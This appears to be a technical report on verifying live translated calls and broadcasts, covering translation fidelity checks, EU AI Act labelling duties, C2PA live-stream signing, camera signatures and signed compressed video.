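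People can still check whether someone kept the original, whether a named service produced the translation, and whether the translation preserved the meaning. Teams keeps the original fairly well. Its recordings contain the speakers' own voices, and its saved transcripts use the languages they spoke. But the recordings leave out the interpretation, and Meet doesn't offer translation in recordings either. If a clerk pays on the wrong day and blames the translator, the recording will contain the director's words but not the translation the clerk heard.

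Several technical methods can help identify the translation service. Google says it puts SynthID, an inaudible watermark, into all audio its models generate. A service could also sign a record of the translation as an edit to the original, or use attestation to show which model ran. These methods help establish where the English audio came from, but they don't check whether the translation is accurate.

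Checking the meaning requires someone or something that understands both languages. In Teams, the translation plays over the original voice and the listener can adjust the balance between them, so a clerk who knows a little German might notice if the translation omits a "nicht" (not). Translated captions are a less useful check. Since October, Meet's captions have matched the translated audio, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the other. An older Google help page, *Learn about Speech Translation*, recommends captions as a supplement. It also suggests the meeting chat, which is a better check for amounts and dates because typed figures don't pass through speech recognition.

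The clerk can also repeat the instruction back to the director. If the clerk has misheard, the director will normally hear the mistake in German and object, unless the translator makes the opposite mistake when translating the repetition. This protects against accidents more than against an adversary who controls the translation server and, like IBM's program, can alter the repetition too. Such interference is harder to notice in a translated call because the clerk may not understand the original speech even when it is audible.

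### A wrong sentence with valid signatures

Suppose the finance director says in German, "Wir zahlen dem Lieferanten die vierzigtausend Euro heute nicht," which means "We are not paying the supplier the forty thousand euros today." The last word, "nicht", means "not". The translation service misses it, and the clerk hears "We are paying the supplier the forty thousand euros today."

Suppose also that every device and server in the meeting signs what it sends. The clerk's software then finds nothing wrong.

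| Check | Result | What is true despite the error |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the German audio | valid | The audio is intact and still contains "nicht" |
| Signature on the English audio | valid | The clerk received exactly what the service produced |
| Signed record of the translation | valid | The service did make the English audio from that German audio |
| Watermark in the English audio | present | The named company's model generated the voice |

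The director is real and present, and the service disclosed the translation, so source authenticity, liveness and declared-change integrity all hold, but fidelity of meaning fails. A wrong number would also pass these checks. German puts the units before the tens, so 48,000 is literally "eight-and-forty thousand", and a service that rendered it as 84,000 would still produce valid signatures.

An adversary who controls the translation server could cause the same error deliberately, because the server holds the key that signs the English audio. The clerk's software cannot distinguish the adversary's sentence from an honest mistake.

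### How often translations go wrong

The German sentence also shows why speed and accuracy conflict. It takes a little under four seconds to say, and the "not" that reverses its meaning comes last, whereas English needs it near the beginning. A translator that starts after two seconds has received roughly "We pay the supplier the". It must wait, find an opening that suits both endings, or guess the ending and perhaps correct the sentence later.

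Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 4 Live Translate measures part of this conflict. According to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), the company ran 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, including German to English, through the old and new models. It timed the wait before the first translated sound, then matched words with their translations and measured the delay between the end of each original word and the start of its translation.

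| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the translation starts | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Average lag behind each word | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |
| Automated quality score, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The new model starts sooner but then falls further behind the speaker, and its translations score better. This pattern fits a model that begins promptly and then waits for context, though that can't be confirmed from the averages. ケータイ Watch's *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026), a Japanese report on the change in Meet, gives a wait of less than two seconds in its headline, which is close to the figure for the first sound. The word a clerk needs may arrive much later, after the director has moved on to another subject.

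The quality score of 0.64 is harder to interpret. It comes from an automated evaluation of translation errors, and GeekRadar points out that it doesn't mean 64 per cent of the words were right. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show how often the model drops a negation, leaves out a clause or invents one. Google ran the test through its developer interface, so the results may not apply to a meeting with poor microphones and people talking over each other.

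Scoring methods can even rank a dangerous translation above a safe one. Misiunas and Ablavatski evaluated the 2025 model with BLEU, a long-established measure that counts how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "We are not paying the supplier the forty thousand euros today", a translation that omits only "not" shares all ten of its words with the reference, eight of its nine pairs, six of its eight triples and five of its seven sequences of four. BLEU combines these fractions, deducts a little because the sentence is short, and gives about 75 out of 100. "The supplier does not get the forty thousand euros today" conveys the right instruction in different words and scores about 42. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over many sentences, which evens out differences in wording, but a rare lost negation then has almost no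 effect on the total.

User reports suggest what kinds of error occur, but not how often. In *TL;DR Google real time translation*, Locaria, a localisation company, judged Meet's first English–Spanish version promising for formal meetings but unreliable for informal, idiomatic or rapid speech. Google staff said in 2025 that the model translated most expressions literally.

A post on Google's developer forum, *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*, reports that the spoken translation lost its final words while the accompanying text was often complete. If that happened to "Pay the Lisbon supplier 40,000 euros, but not before Friday", a clerk could hear a fluent instruction to pay at once. One developer's experience with a preview model doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to read the text as well as listen.

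### YouTube's undisclosed enhancement

People who switch on translation know they are hearing a machine, but they may not know when a server has sharpened a picture or smoothed a face. The best-documented dispute about such changes concerns recorded videos uploaded to YouTube, not a live feed.

In 2025 YouTube applied machine learning to some Shorts, its short vertical videos, without telling their creators. PPC Land traces complaints to June. Rick Beato, a music educator with more than five million subscribers, told the BBC in August that his hair looked strange and that he almost seemed to be wearing makeup. According to TechSpot's *YouTube confirms AI alterations to Shorts, raising concerns among creators*, he had used no filter. The guitarist Rhett Shull found similar distortions in his videos.

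YouTube confirmed the processing but disputed the description. Rene Ritchie, who handles its creator relations, called it an experiment with "traditional machine learning technology", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts*. The company said it was removing blur and noise and improving clarity. This defence has some merit, since YouTube has always compressed and rescaled videos and nobody expects to get back the exact file they uploaded. Shull objected that the result looked like AI-generated video, so viewers might think a creator had faked a genuine recording.

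Both sides could be right about the technology, because a sharpening filter can make skin look artificial without inventing a scene. But calling the method traditional doesn't amount to disclosure. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, stresses that neither the creators nor their viewers knew about the changes. In the terms used for live calls, the edits failed declared-change integrity, though they apparently preserved the videos' meaning. According to Creator Handbook, Ritchie said after the complaints that YouTube was working on a way to opt out.

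The creators noticed the changes because they knew their own appearance and could watch the published version. A speaker in a live meeting usually sees only the local camera picture, while the other participants see only the processed one. Unless someone compares the two, a similar change on a meeting server could go unnoticed much longer than it did on YouTube.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires disclosure of some of these changes. The article's duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The timetable for the marking duty also depended on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU had not yet adopted when the law firm Slaughter and May wrote about it in June.

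Under the Act, *providers*, the companies that supply AI systems, must add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. *Deployers*, who use the systems for non-personal purposes, must tell people when content is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated media that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

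A translation in the director's simulated voice is synthetic audio, so the marking duty appears to apply to Google and Microsoft. It is less clear whether the voice counts as a deepfake, because it resembles a real person, but a listener who has just chosen to hear a translation is unlikely to think the director is actually speaking English.

Providers don't have to mark output when the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or when it doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. This exception easily covers removing the hum of a fan. It is a poor fit for translation, which replaces the input even when it preserves the meaning. The noise removal that deleted the director's "not" is harder to classify, because the software was performing a standard editing function and a provider could argue that the result needs no mark. The exception doesn't apply to the deployer's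 duty to disclose deepfakes.

Live video has no general exemption. People must receive the information clearly and no later than when they first encounter the content, so a notice after the meeting would come too late. The first draft of the accompanying code of practice, from December 2025, proposed a disclaimer at the start of real-time deepfake video and, where feasible, an icon that stays on screen throughout.

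The European Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Independent experts wrote it, and signing it is voluntary for companies. It calls for providers to use digitally signed metadata and imperceptible marks, though Tech Policy Press notes that it doesn't prescribe a single technical solution. In a live call, any server that decodes and re-encodes the stream may drop the metadata. A watermark in the sound itself is more likely to reach the listener, but it is useful only if the listener's software checks for it.

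### What a label proves

A valid signed label shows that the holder of a particular key declared the content artificial or edited. A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model generated the sound. Neither shows that the translation is accurate, that the original speaker was genuine or that the speaker agreed to the words.

A missing label proves even less. The software may fall under the editing exception, a server may have removed the metadata, or the caller may be a criminal with no interest in complying. Malware on the clerk's device could also hide a label or display a false one.

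Labels that mark speech as synthetic become less informative as translation becomes more common. In a meeting where Google Meet translates every remark, every voice listeners hear is synthetic and carries the same watermark, whether or not the translation is accurate. A detector for synthetic speech would probably flag all of them, including the accurate translations. To distinguish a genuine translation from a fraud, software would need to trace the synthetic voice back to authenticated original speech, and someone who understands both languages would still have to compare the translation with the original.

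## Signed live broadcasts under the C2PA standard

Viewers of a broadcast can't compare security codes with the speaker or ask the speaker to repeat a figure, so they depend on a chain of companies that encode, store, deliver and sometimes dub the stream. The main technical standard for checking such a chain comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

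The standard's central element is the *manifest*, a signed record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. A manifest contains statements (such as which tool made an edit), a list of those statements, and a digital signature over the list. One statement is a hash of the media, which ties the record to particular bytes. A file can carry several manifests, one for each stage of its history. The public name for these records is Content Credentials.

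Suppose a business channel streams a company's annual results presentation, and the finance director says, "We will not cut the dividend." Investors may trade on that sentence within seconds, so a check that works only after the presentation ends is of little use to them.

### Why nobody can sign a live stream as one finished file

For finished recordings, C2PA uses a *Merkle tree*, which lets viewers check one segment without downloading the whole file, as they would have to if the publisher signed a single hash of it. For a programme of eight segments, each a few seconds long, the publisher hashes each segment, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four values. Repeating this gives two values and then one, which goes into the signed manifest. To check the fifth segment, a player needs that segment and three hashes: one for the sixth segment, one for the seventh and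 eight together, and one for the first four. With these it can recalculate the final value.

The publisher can't calculate the final value before the eighth segment exists. *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), from the video security vendor Irdeto, gives the example of a live interview, where nobody can know what the guest will say next.

One way to sign a live broadcast is to sign the whole stream again each time it grows. Nys (2025) tried this in *Design and Implementation of Content Provenance using C2PA Signatures in Live Streaming*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Berlin, when the standard had no rules for live video. Players could validate the segments, but each new segment required signing and uploading all the earlier ones again. Eventually the computer could not keep up, and the stream began to stall.

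Nys then tested two alternatives. The first put segments into groups of eight, each with its own Merkle tree, so that only the current group needed new signatures. The second used a *rolling hash*, which combines each segment's hash with the result for the previous segment. The table shows results for 100 segments on a laptop, averaged over ten runs. The times for re-signing everything follow from the number of segments the laptop could sign per second, and the upload sizes from the average size of a 4K segment.

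| Method | Signing time, 720p video | Signing time, 4K video | Upload for one new 4K segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything again | 1.2 seconds at the 100th segment | 7.7 seconds at the 100th segment | about 375 MB at the 100th segment |
| Groups of eight | up to about 0.1 seconds | up to about 0.7 seconds | up to about 30 MB |
| Rolling hash | 0.02 seconds on average | 0.09 seconds on average | about 4 MB |

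The bit rates and file sizes imply that each segment held slightly less than two seconds of video. At the measured speeds, once a 4K stream had run for about 40 seconds, or a 720p stream for about four and a half minutes, signing all the video so far again would take longer than one segment lasts.

Both alternatives were fast enough. With groups of eight, however, the manifest grew throughout the broadcast, and Nys noted that someone could tamper with the stream by replacing a whole group. The rolling hash prevented this by linking each segment to the one before, but it departed from the C2PA specification, and the publisher still had to update the file at the start of the stream for every new segment. The tests measured speed and upload size but did not measure resistance to attack. They also used only one quality level at a time, while real players switch levels as the connection changes.

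### The two methods in version 2.3

Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (5 January 2026) added rules for live video. Both of its live-video methods sign each segment separately instead of using one signature for the whole programme.

The simpler method puts a full manifest, with its own certificate and signature, in every segment. The manifest contains the segment's hash, an identifier for the stream, a sequence number and the identifier of the previous segment's manifest, which links the segments in a chain.

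The other method sends the manifest once, in the *initialisation segment*, a small file that a player downloads first to learn how to decode the stream. This manifest lists one or more *session keys*, which are short-lived signing keys used during one live stream. The broadcaster vouches for them with a longer-lived key. Each later segment carries only a short message, signed with a session key, that contains the segment's sequence number, the segment's hash and the manifest's identifier.

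The session-key section of C2PA's *Content Credentials* gives an example of a key change. The broadcaster creates the first key at 10:00 and makes it valid for 65 minutes, starting with segment 175. It creates the second key at 11:00, starting with segment 1,975. If each segment lasts two seconds, the 1,800 segments from the first key's start to the second's fill an hour. The two keys overlap for five minutes so that the change doesn't interrupt the stream.

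The long-lived key signs the manifest that lists the session key, and the session key signs the broadcaster's certificate. The second signature shows that the holder of the session key agreed to the connection, so a broadcaster can't list someone else's public key as its own. Short validity periods limit the damage from theft, because a thief who copies a session key from a streaming server can sign false segments only until that key expires. However, 65 minutes is still long enough to replace an entire results presentation.

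C2PA doesn't require players to support both methods, so a correctly signed stream may reach a player that can't check it. The specification also allows other methods, including ones that chain values from segment to segment as Nys did, provided they use the standard way of hashing segments and carrying manifests.

### What the signatures cost in bandwidth

Live streaming services reduce picture quality when a connection is slow, so a large signature could give viewers a worse picture. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (February 2026) reported that session keys added 0.56 per cent to the data in its proof of concept. Earlier work had reported that including a full manifest in every segment added about 5 per cent for streams below 1.5 megabits a second.

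A four-second segment at 1 megabit a second is 500 kilobytes. At those rates, the session-key method adds 2.8 kilobytes to each segment and the full manifest adds 25 kilobytes. An hour of video has 900 segments, so each viewer downloads an extra 2.5 megabytes with session keys or 22.5 megabytes with full manifests.

The percentages depend heavily on the stream's bitrate. A sharper picture doesn't make a manifest much larger, so the same 25 kilobytes would add only about 0.6 per cent to a four-second segment at 8 megabits a second. The percentages would be higher for audio, because the standard applies to each track separately and four seconds of audio at 128 kilobits a second take up only 64 kilobytes. If the added data were the same size as for video, a full manifest would add 39 per cent to the audio track, and a session-key message would add about 4 per cent.

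Unified Streaming took the 5 per cent figure from other people's work, so the comparison isn't a side-by-side test. The direction of the result is still convincing, because only one of the methods repeats the whole manifest every few seconds.

### The player's checks, in order

The Streaming Video Technology Alliance, an industry association, publishes a software library that lets web players perform these checks. The Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes the library's use with session keys.

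The player first checks that the manifest's signature is correct and that nobody has changed the statements in the manifest. It must also decide whether to trust the signing certificate. C2PA maintains a *trust list* of authorities that may issue these certificates, but only for products that its conformance programme has approved. An older interim list still exists, but C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026. Certificates on the old list will eventually expire, although anything signed while they were valid will still pass under the older rules.

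Approval covers the product, not the broadcaster or its journalism, and an approved encoder will sign a report whether or not it is true. Irdeto mentions a separate identity extension, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, that can name the person or organisation behind the content. An investor who wants to know whether the business channel produced the stream needs that name as well as a valid certificate.

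The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Results and Error Codes* lists codes for broken signatures and altered statements, but none for a certificate from outside the trust list. The library returns the certificate and its issuer's name to the player. A developer who relies only on the library's "valid" result may therefore not be checking whether the certificate is trusted.

The player then checks that the session key belongs with the broadcaster's certificate and has not expired. When a segment arrives, the player finds the key named in the segment's short message and uses it to verify the message's signature. If the player does not recognize the key, it can look for a newer manifest in the segment or at a web address given in the message. During a long broadcast, C2PA recommends checking again that the certificate has not been revoked.

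The player then hashes the segment and compares the result with the hash in the signed message. The hash excludes the message itself, because a message can't contain a hash of its own finished contents.

Next, the sequence number must not be lower than the first number allowed for that session key, which prevents a new key from signing older parts of the stream. C2PA also requires the numbers to rise by one with each segment, but its list of validation failures for the session-key method doesn't include missing or repeated numbers. The alliance's library adds this check by storing the last 32 numbers and reporting gaps, duplicates and segments in the wrong order.

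When every segment has a full manifest, the player can also check continuity directly. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation* explains that each segment must name the manifest of the one before it. The player cannot make this check on the first segment it receives, because it has nothing to compare it with. The session-key method has no such chain and relies on the sequence numbers for continuity.

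The specification and the library sometimes use different error codes for the same failure. For a broken chain, the specification prescribes an "invalid segment" code, while the library returns a code for an invalid continuity method. The viewer would see a failure either way, but a broadcaster monitoring thousands of players could misread the cause.

### Six things that can happen to one segment

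Suppose segment 240 contains the director's sentence about the dividend. The table shows what a player would report if it followed the specification's rules and ran the alliance's sequence check.

| What happens to segment 240 | With session keys | With a full manifest in every segment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the sound | 240 fails because its hash is wrong | 240 fails because its hash is wrong |
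| It never arrives | When 241 arrives, the player reports that 240 is missing | 241 fails because it names a manifest the player has not received |
| It arrives after 241 | The player reports a gap, then a segment out of order | 241 fails the continuity check, then 240 fails because its number is too low |
| It arrives a second time | The player reports a duplicate or a segment out of order | The repeat fails because its number is not higher than the last one |
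| Someone removes its signature | 240 fails under the specification | 240 fails under the specification |
| Someone else signs the whole stream again | All segments can pass, under the other signer's certificate | All segments can pass, under the other signer's certificate |

These reports don't show the cause. A failed hash may come from a deleted "not" or from a server that recompressed the picture without signing its output, and a missing segment may result from censorship or a bad connection. If technical faults often trigger these warnings, viewers may learn to ignore them, as callers may learn to ignore security codes that raise false alarms.

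Players don't have to stop when a check fails. Haller describes a demonstration by the software company Qualabs, which worked with Google and C2PA's live-video group. Its player marks each segment as a pass or a fail and keeps playing by default. The player in the Berlin thesis coloured its timeline blue for valid sections, red for invalid ones and grey for unknown ones. A viewer listening without watching the timeline could hear "We will cut the dividend" in an invalid section and miss the red mark.

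The C2PA specification and the alliance's sample code handle a removed signature differently. Under the specification, a segment with neither a manifest nor a signed message is invalid. The alliance's function returns no result for such a segment, and the sample code skips to the next one. If only segment 240 lacks its signature, the next segment will still reveal a gap in the numbers. If many segments in a row lack signatures, a player that follows the sample code will record no failures during that time. Developers therefore have to treat a missing signature as a failure once a stream has started with credentials.

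A stream without credentials is harder to judge, because most streams have none and ordinary players ignore those that exist. Missing credentials are a reason for suspicion only if the channel has promised to sign everything.

A replay can involve several genuine segments taken from one broadcast and inserted into another. They would fail validation there because the second stream lists different session keys or has a different stream identifier. Unified Streaming built a man-in-the-middle test framework for leaked content that reappears in other live streams, but its published summary gives no results, so it doesn't show how reliably players catch such replays.

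Replaying a complete broadcast from its first segment preserves all the signatures, numbers and links. Key expiry dates help, but the specification and the library apply them differently. The specification calls for comparing the segment's time with the key's validity period, which lets people watch a signed recording later. The library rejects a key once it has expired, which blocks replays of old broadcasts but would also block honest recordings. Neither rule detects a replay that starts while the key is still valid, so the viewer needs a clock in the picture or another source to notice it.

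The most important attack by an adversary who can change everything on the way to the viewer is to remove the channel's signatures and sign the whole stream again. If the new certificate is not on the trust list, a player that checks should show the stream as untrusted. If it is on the list, every check succeeds and only the signer's name is different, so the signatures protect only viewers who read the name and know which one to expect.

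An adversary who controls the channel's signing server can send false segments under the channel's own name. The server signs whatever it receives with the channel's session key, so the false segments are validly signed. Controlling the viewer's device is equally effective, as it is in calls.

### Signing a dubbed or re-encoded stream

An honest dubbing service also has to replace the original signatures, for the same reason a meeting translator does. If the director presents in German and an AI service dubs the broadcast into English, the service can sign its own version under C2PA and identify the original as its source.

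C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of an editor who opens a signed newspaper photo, crops it and darkens the edges. The new manifest lists both edits and names the original photo as the "parent" of the edited one. A service that dubs a German stream into English can do the same. It verifies each German segment, produces the English sound, hashes the result and signs it with its own key. The manifest names the German stream as the parent and can record the source and target languages in standard C2PA fields. An AI encoding service follows the same steps but declares a change of format or picture quality instead.

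The investor's player can then verify that the service made the English track. It can also check the channel's signature on the original manifest if that manifest travels with the stream. But the player no longer has the German sound, so it can't check the German hash. It relies on the service's signed statement that the original was intact when it arrived. A dishonest service could name a genuine presentation as the parent of an invented translation. As in translated meetings, valid signatures also don't rule out an honest mistake.

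If the channel switches on dubbing ten minutes into a programme, the original manifest no longer describes the stream correctly. C2PA requires a new manifest when the provenance changes and recommends new session keys at the same time. If every segment carries a full manifest, the service can simply change the description in the next segment.

Norsk's *C2paSigningSettings interface*, from the documentation for a live-video processing product, shows how one company has built this chain. Norsk offers both signing methods and lets an operator choose between two roles. A "root signer" signs whatever it receives without linking it to an earlier signature. The other role is for incoming signed streams that the software verifies before signing. The root signer is the default, which suits a channel signing its own studio feed, but a dubbing service that kept this default would produce valid signatures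 with no link to the original.

The link can also fail while the service is running. According to Norsk, this happens when verification is switched off, when a segment fails its check, or during a gap at startup. The software then keeps the programme on air by signing its output without a parent, and notifies the operator that the chain has dropped. A viewer's player, however, would receive a correctly signed segment and would have to detect that the reference to the original was missing.

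Older equipment causes more ordinary breaks. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, a report on an April 2026 conference of the press technology body IPTC, says that the cryptography works but the infrastructure around it does not. Older tools discard the credentials when they import a file, and changing the format invalidates the hash. At the conference, Marcos Armstrong of CBC/Radio-Canada and Marianne Fjellhaug of Media Cluster Norway presented a framework for media workflows developed with more than 20 media organisations.

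Irdeto is more optimistic about delivery, saying that C2PA's live method works with existing content delivery networks, copy protection and video formats, and needs no changes to the playlists that tell players which segments to fetch. The two accounts are compatible because signatures survive when a network stores and forwards the signed segments unchanged, but are lost when a production tool rewrites the segments, unless the tool can sign them again.

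### Trials by broadcasters

In September 2026 Sony and the news agency Reuters announced what they called the first "near-live" workflow to combine C2PA records with TAMS, an open system for storing and finding pieces of media by time. *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the companies describe a trusted chain through editing, packaging and distribution. Many older systems lose the C2PA records at these stages, so the trial addresses a harder problem than signing a finished clip. Because the workflow is near-live, the trial isn't evidence that the approach works for programmes that viewers watch as they happen.

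Reuters has continued to promote the approach. In *Why open standards 'can get everyone on the same journey'* (Priestley, 2026), Joseph Delshadian and Mark Hooper of Reuters discuss how C2PA and TAMS could shape the handling and verification of news footage. A shared standard matters particularly to a news agency because its footage passes to many broadcasters, which could not check or extend a provenance chain that only Reuters could read.

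Public broadcasters have a related interest in proving that their own footage is real. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a Japanese report on a provenance summit in Tokyo, 小寺 (2026) discusses how Ukraine's public broadcaster has responded to wartime disinformation. 小寺 argues that C2PA, which people first expected to expose fakes, is now mainly useful for proving that real footage is real, because generated video can be indistinguishable from it. This fits the technology's abilities, since signatures can support a broadcaster's claim to its own stream but can't identify every false stream that lacks them.

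In November SMPTE, the professional society that sets many technical standards for film and television, published an engineering report on content authenticity. Priestley (2026), in *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*, writes that the report sets out several requirements and recommends further collaboration and possibly new standards. There is still little public evidence for fully live use. The Qualabs system was a demonstration that its makers describe as unsuitable for production, and Unified Streaming's was a proof of concept. Neither project published results from a large audience.

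### Why the credentials don't fit the airwaves

According to C2PA, version 2.3 of its standard enables Content Credentials for live broadcast and streaming. For now, this works much better for broadcasts watched over the internet than for those received through an aerial. The specification covers video in the ISO base media file format, which internet services commonly use, and explicitly excludes MPEG transport streams, the format that most digital television transmitters send. The Japanese report identifies the same obstacle for Japan's broadcasters, which can't carry the credentials on their broadcast signal.

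A broadcaster can't solve this by copying the signatures from its internet stream. The transmitter usually sends a different encoding of the programme, divided into different packets, so the hashes wouldn't match even if every word and picture were the same. The broadcast signal would need its own credentials, a standard place to carry them and television sets that can check them.

Broadcast television also works in only one direction. An internet player can download a missing manifest or check whether a certificate has been revoked. A set with only an aerial has to wait for the broadcaster to transmit that information, and must already contain an up-to-date trust list. Many households keep a television for ten years or more, far longer than the session keys or most certificates would last.

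Until broadcasters and manufacturers agree on a solution, the investor watching the results through an aerial can't verify the director's sentence from the signal. The channel can offer a signed stream on its website for comparison, but this only helps viewers who already doubt the television version.

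## Signing at the camera and inside the compressed video

A broadcaster that signs video at its encoder vouches only for what the encoder received. If someone replaces the feed between the camera and the control room, the replacement video gets a valid signature. Signing inside the camera protects that part of the route too. Some cameras sign finished files, and others sign the compressed video continuously as it leaves the device.

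### How a camera signs a picture

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes how Canon cameras with specially written software sign images. The camera computes a hash of the image's pixels and metadata, such as the date and exposure settings. It signs the hash with a private key held in protected hardware and writes the signature into the file. The key can't leave that hardware, so even an adversary who owns the camera can't copy the key to a laptop and use it to sign any image in the camera's name.

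People who check the signature also need evidence that the key belongs to a real camera. Google's Pixel 10 phones provide it through attestation, which, according to Red Hot Cyber, lets Google's certificate authority verify both the hardware and the app requesting a certificate. The phone's Titan M2 security chip generates and stores the keys. Each photo gets a new key, so nobody can use the keys to link two photos to one phone. Google reports that the camera app has achieved Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

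Owners of dedicated cameras have more to set up. Nikon's manual page *New Setup Menu Item* tells users to import a certificate from a certificate vendor. Sony supplies a free default certificate but warns that it doesn't guarantee the validity of the C2PA signature. For that guarantee, the owner needs a certificate that meets the standard of a trust list. Two identical Sony cameras with different certificates can therefore produce files that a C2PA checker treats differently.

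### What the camera does before it signs

A camera alters a picture before signing it. Most sensors record only one colour at each point, so software estimates the other two. The software also reduces noise, adjusts brightness and, on many phones, merges several exposures before compressing the result. A signature on the finished file can't show whether one of these steps added or removed a detail.

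Apple (2026) raised this problem when it introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode that produces a photograph with a secure timestamp. Apple argues that the chain of trust has to cover both the sensor and the software that interprets its data. It criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching their records after capture, and for tying pictures to a device or person when the photographer may be in danger. Apple is promoting a competing product, and the Pixel's single-use keys partly answer the privacy objection. The objection about software is harder to answer, because every modern camera depends on software to interpret sensor data.

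Security cameras have the same gap. ONVIF, an industry body, sets common standards for them. Under its *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera hashes encoded frames, and the guarantee starts when the device transmits them. If a noise filter inside the camera blurred away a figure in a dark corner, the signature would still be valid. Yet ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a set of questions and answers, tells users that signing proves video is unaltered since it left the camera sensor.

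### A signature inside the compressed video

C2PA's live signatures depend on the file format that carries the video, so they don't fit the transport streams of digital television. The Joint Video Experts Team (JVET), which develops the H.264, H.265 and H.266 compression standards, has designed a way to put the signature in the compressed video itself. *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (2025), by Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, describes the design, which the institute contributed to.

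Compressed video consists of packets called *NAL units*. Most carry parts of the picture, but some carry *supplemental enhancement information* (SEI) messages, which a player doesn't need in order to show the video. JVET added three SEI messages for signing video. The first marks the start of signed content, identifies the hash method and points to the signer's certificate. The second assigns pictures to groups, which matters when a stream has several layers. The third carries a signature.

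The encoder signs one *random-access segment* at a time, each starting at a point where a player can begin decoding without any earlier data. Each signature covers a hash of the current segment and a hash of the previous one. As in C2PA's chained method, this link exposes deletions and rearrangements.

Suppose the segments last two seconds, and an investor joins the results presentation at the start of segment 240, as the finance director says, "We will not cut the dividend." The signature for 240 covers the hashes of 240 and 239, but the investor's player never received 239, so it can't check that signature. The signature for 241 covers the hashes of 241 and 240. The player has both segments, so if that check succeeds, it confirms both. The investor waits about four seconds from the start of the sentence for confirmation, while someone who had already been watching would wait about two.

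The same rule applies when the network loses a packet from segment 240. The player can't compute the correct hash for 240, so the signatures for both 240 and 241 fail. The signature for 242 covers only 241 and 242, so it succeeds and confirms 241. Only segment 240 remains unconfirmed, but the player has to revise its earlier result for 241, and a viewer may already have seen two warnings.

Deliberate omissions are easier to handle. Many meeting servers adapt to slow connections by dropping layers of the video. A stream may contain, for example, a base layer of 30 frames a second and a second layer that raises the rate to 60. JVET's design signs each layer separately. The base layer's signature doesn't depend on the second layer, so it stays valid when a server drops that layer. The second layer's signature also covers the hash of the base layer, so nobody can combine the second layer with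 a different base.

Broadcasters also interrupt streams on purpose, for example to insert advertisements. The signer can mark a segment as the first or last of a signed stretch, and the signature covers these marks. A player can then distinguish a planned break from a missing beginning or end.

Sound needs its own signature, so an adversary might pair genuine pictures with genuine sound from another occasion. To prevent this, the signer can put the same identifier in the video and in each matching audio track. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of one video with soundtracks in two languages. They report that MPEG, which sets many audio standards, is developing the matching mechanism for sound. The identifier isn't secret, so a match is meaningful only if the player also checks who signed each track.

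A signature at this level should survive when software moves the same compressed video from one container format to another, so it is a plausible candidate for broadcasts received through an aerial, provided television sets can check it. Pfaff and colleagues explain the design but don't report how much data it adds or any trial results. The best available figures come from security cameras, which use a similar method.

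### Security cameras that sign continuously

Axis, a Swedish manufacturer, launched an open-source project for signing security camera video at the end of 2021. ONVIF is standardizing a closely related method as an add-on, and expects to publish the final version at the end of 2026. Both methods cover H.264 and H.265 video, but ONVIF's doesn't yet cover sound.

Under ONVIF's rules, a camera processes one *group of pictures* at a time. The group starts with a complete frame, and the later frames mostly describe changes from it. The camera hashes the complete frame, then hashes each later frame and combines the result with the complete frame's hash, so nobody can move a frame to another group unnoticed. The camera lists these values in a document, along with start and end times and the hash of the previous group's first frame. Secure hardware signs the document, and the camera inserts it into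 the stream as an SEI message.

Because the ONVIF message contains the list itself, a player can check frames individually. If the network loses one, the player can identify the gap and report the video as authentic with missing parts. JVET's design has no such list, so a lost packet leaves the whole segment unconfirmed. The ONVIF message also includes the hash that links it to the previous group, so a viewer who joins midway can check the first complete group as soon as its signature arrives, if the player has the camera's certificates.

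The list takes up space. Axis' *Signed video* gives the extra data for its own system, in kilobits a second.

| Frames per second | One group per second | One group every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 | 12 |
| 15 | 23 | 14 |
| 30 | 27 | 17 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 |

Signing data adds 1.8 or 1.1 per cent to a stream of 1.5 megabits a second at 30 frames a second. Both figures are higher than the 0.56 per cent Unified Streaming reported for C2PA session keys, although the two tests used different streams. At 1.8 per cent, one camera produces about 290 megabytes of signing data a day, which matters to a company that pays for cloud traffic from hundreds of cameras.

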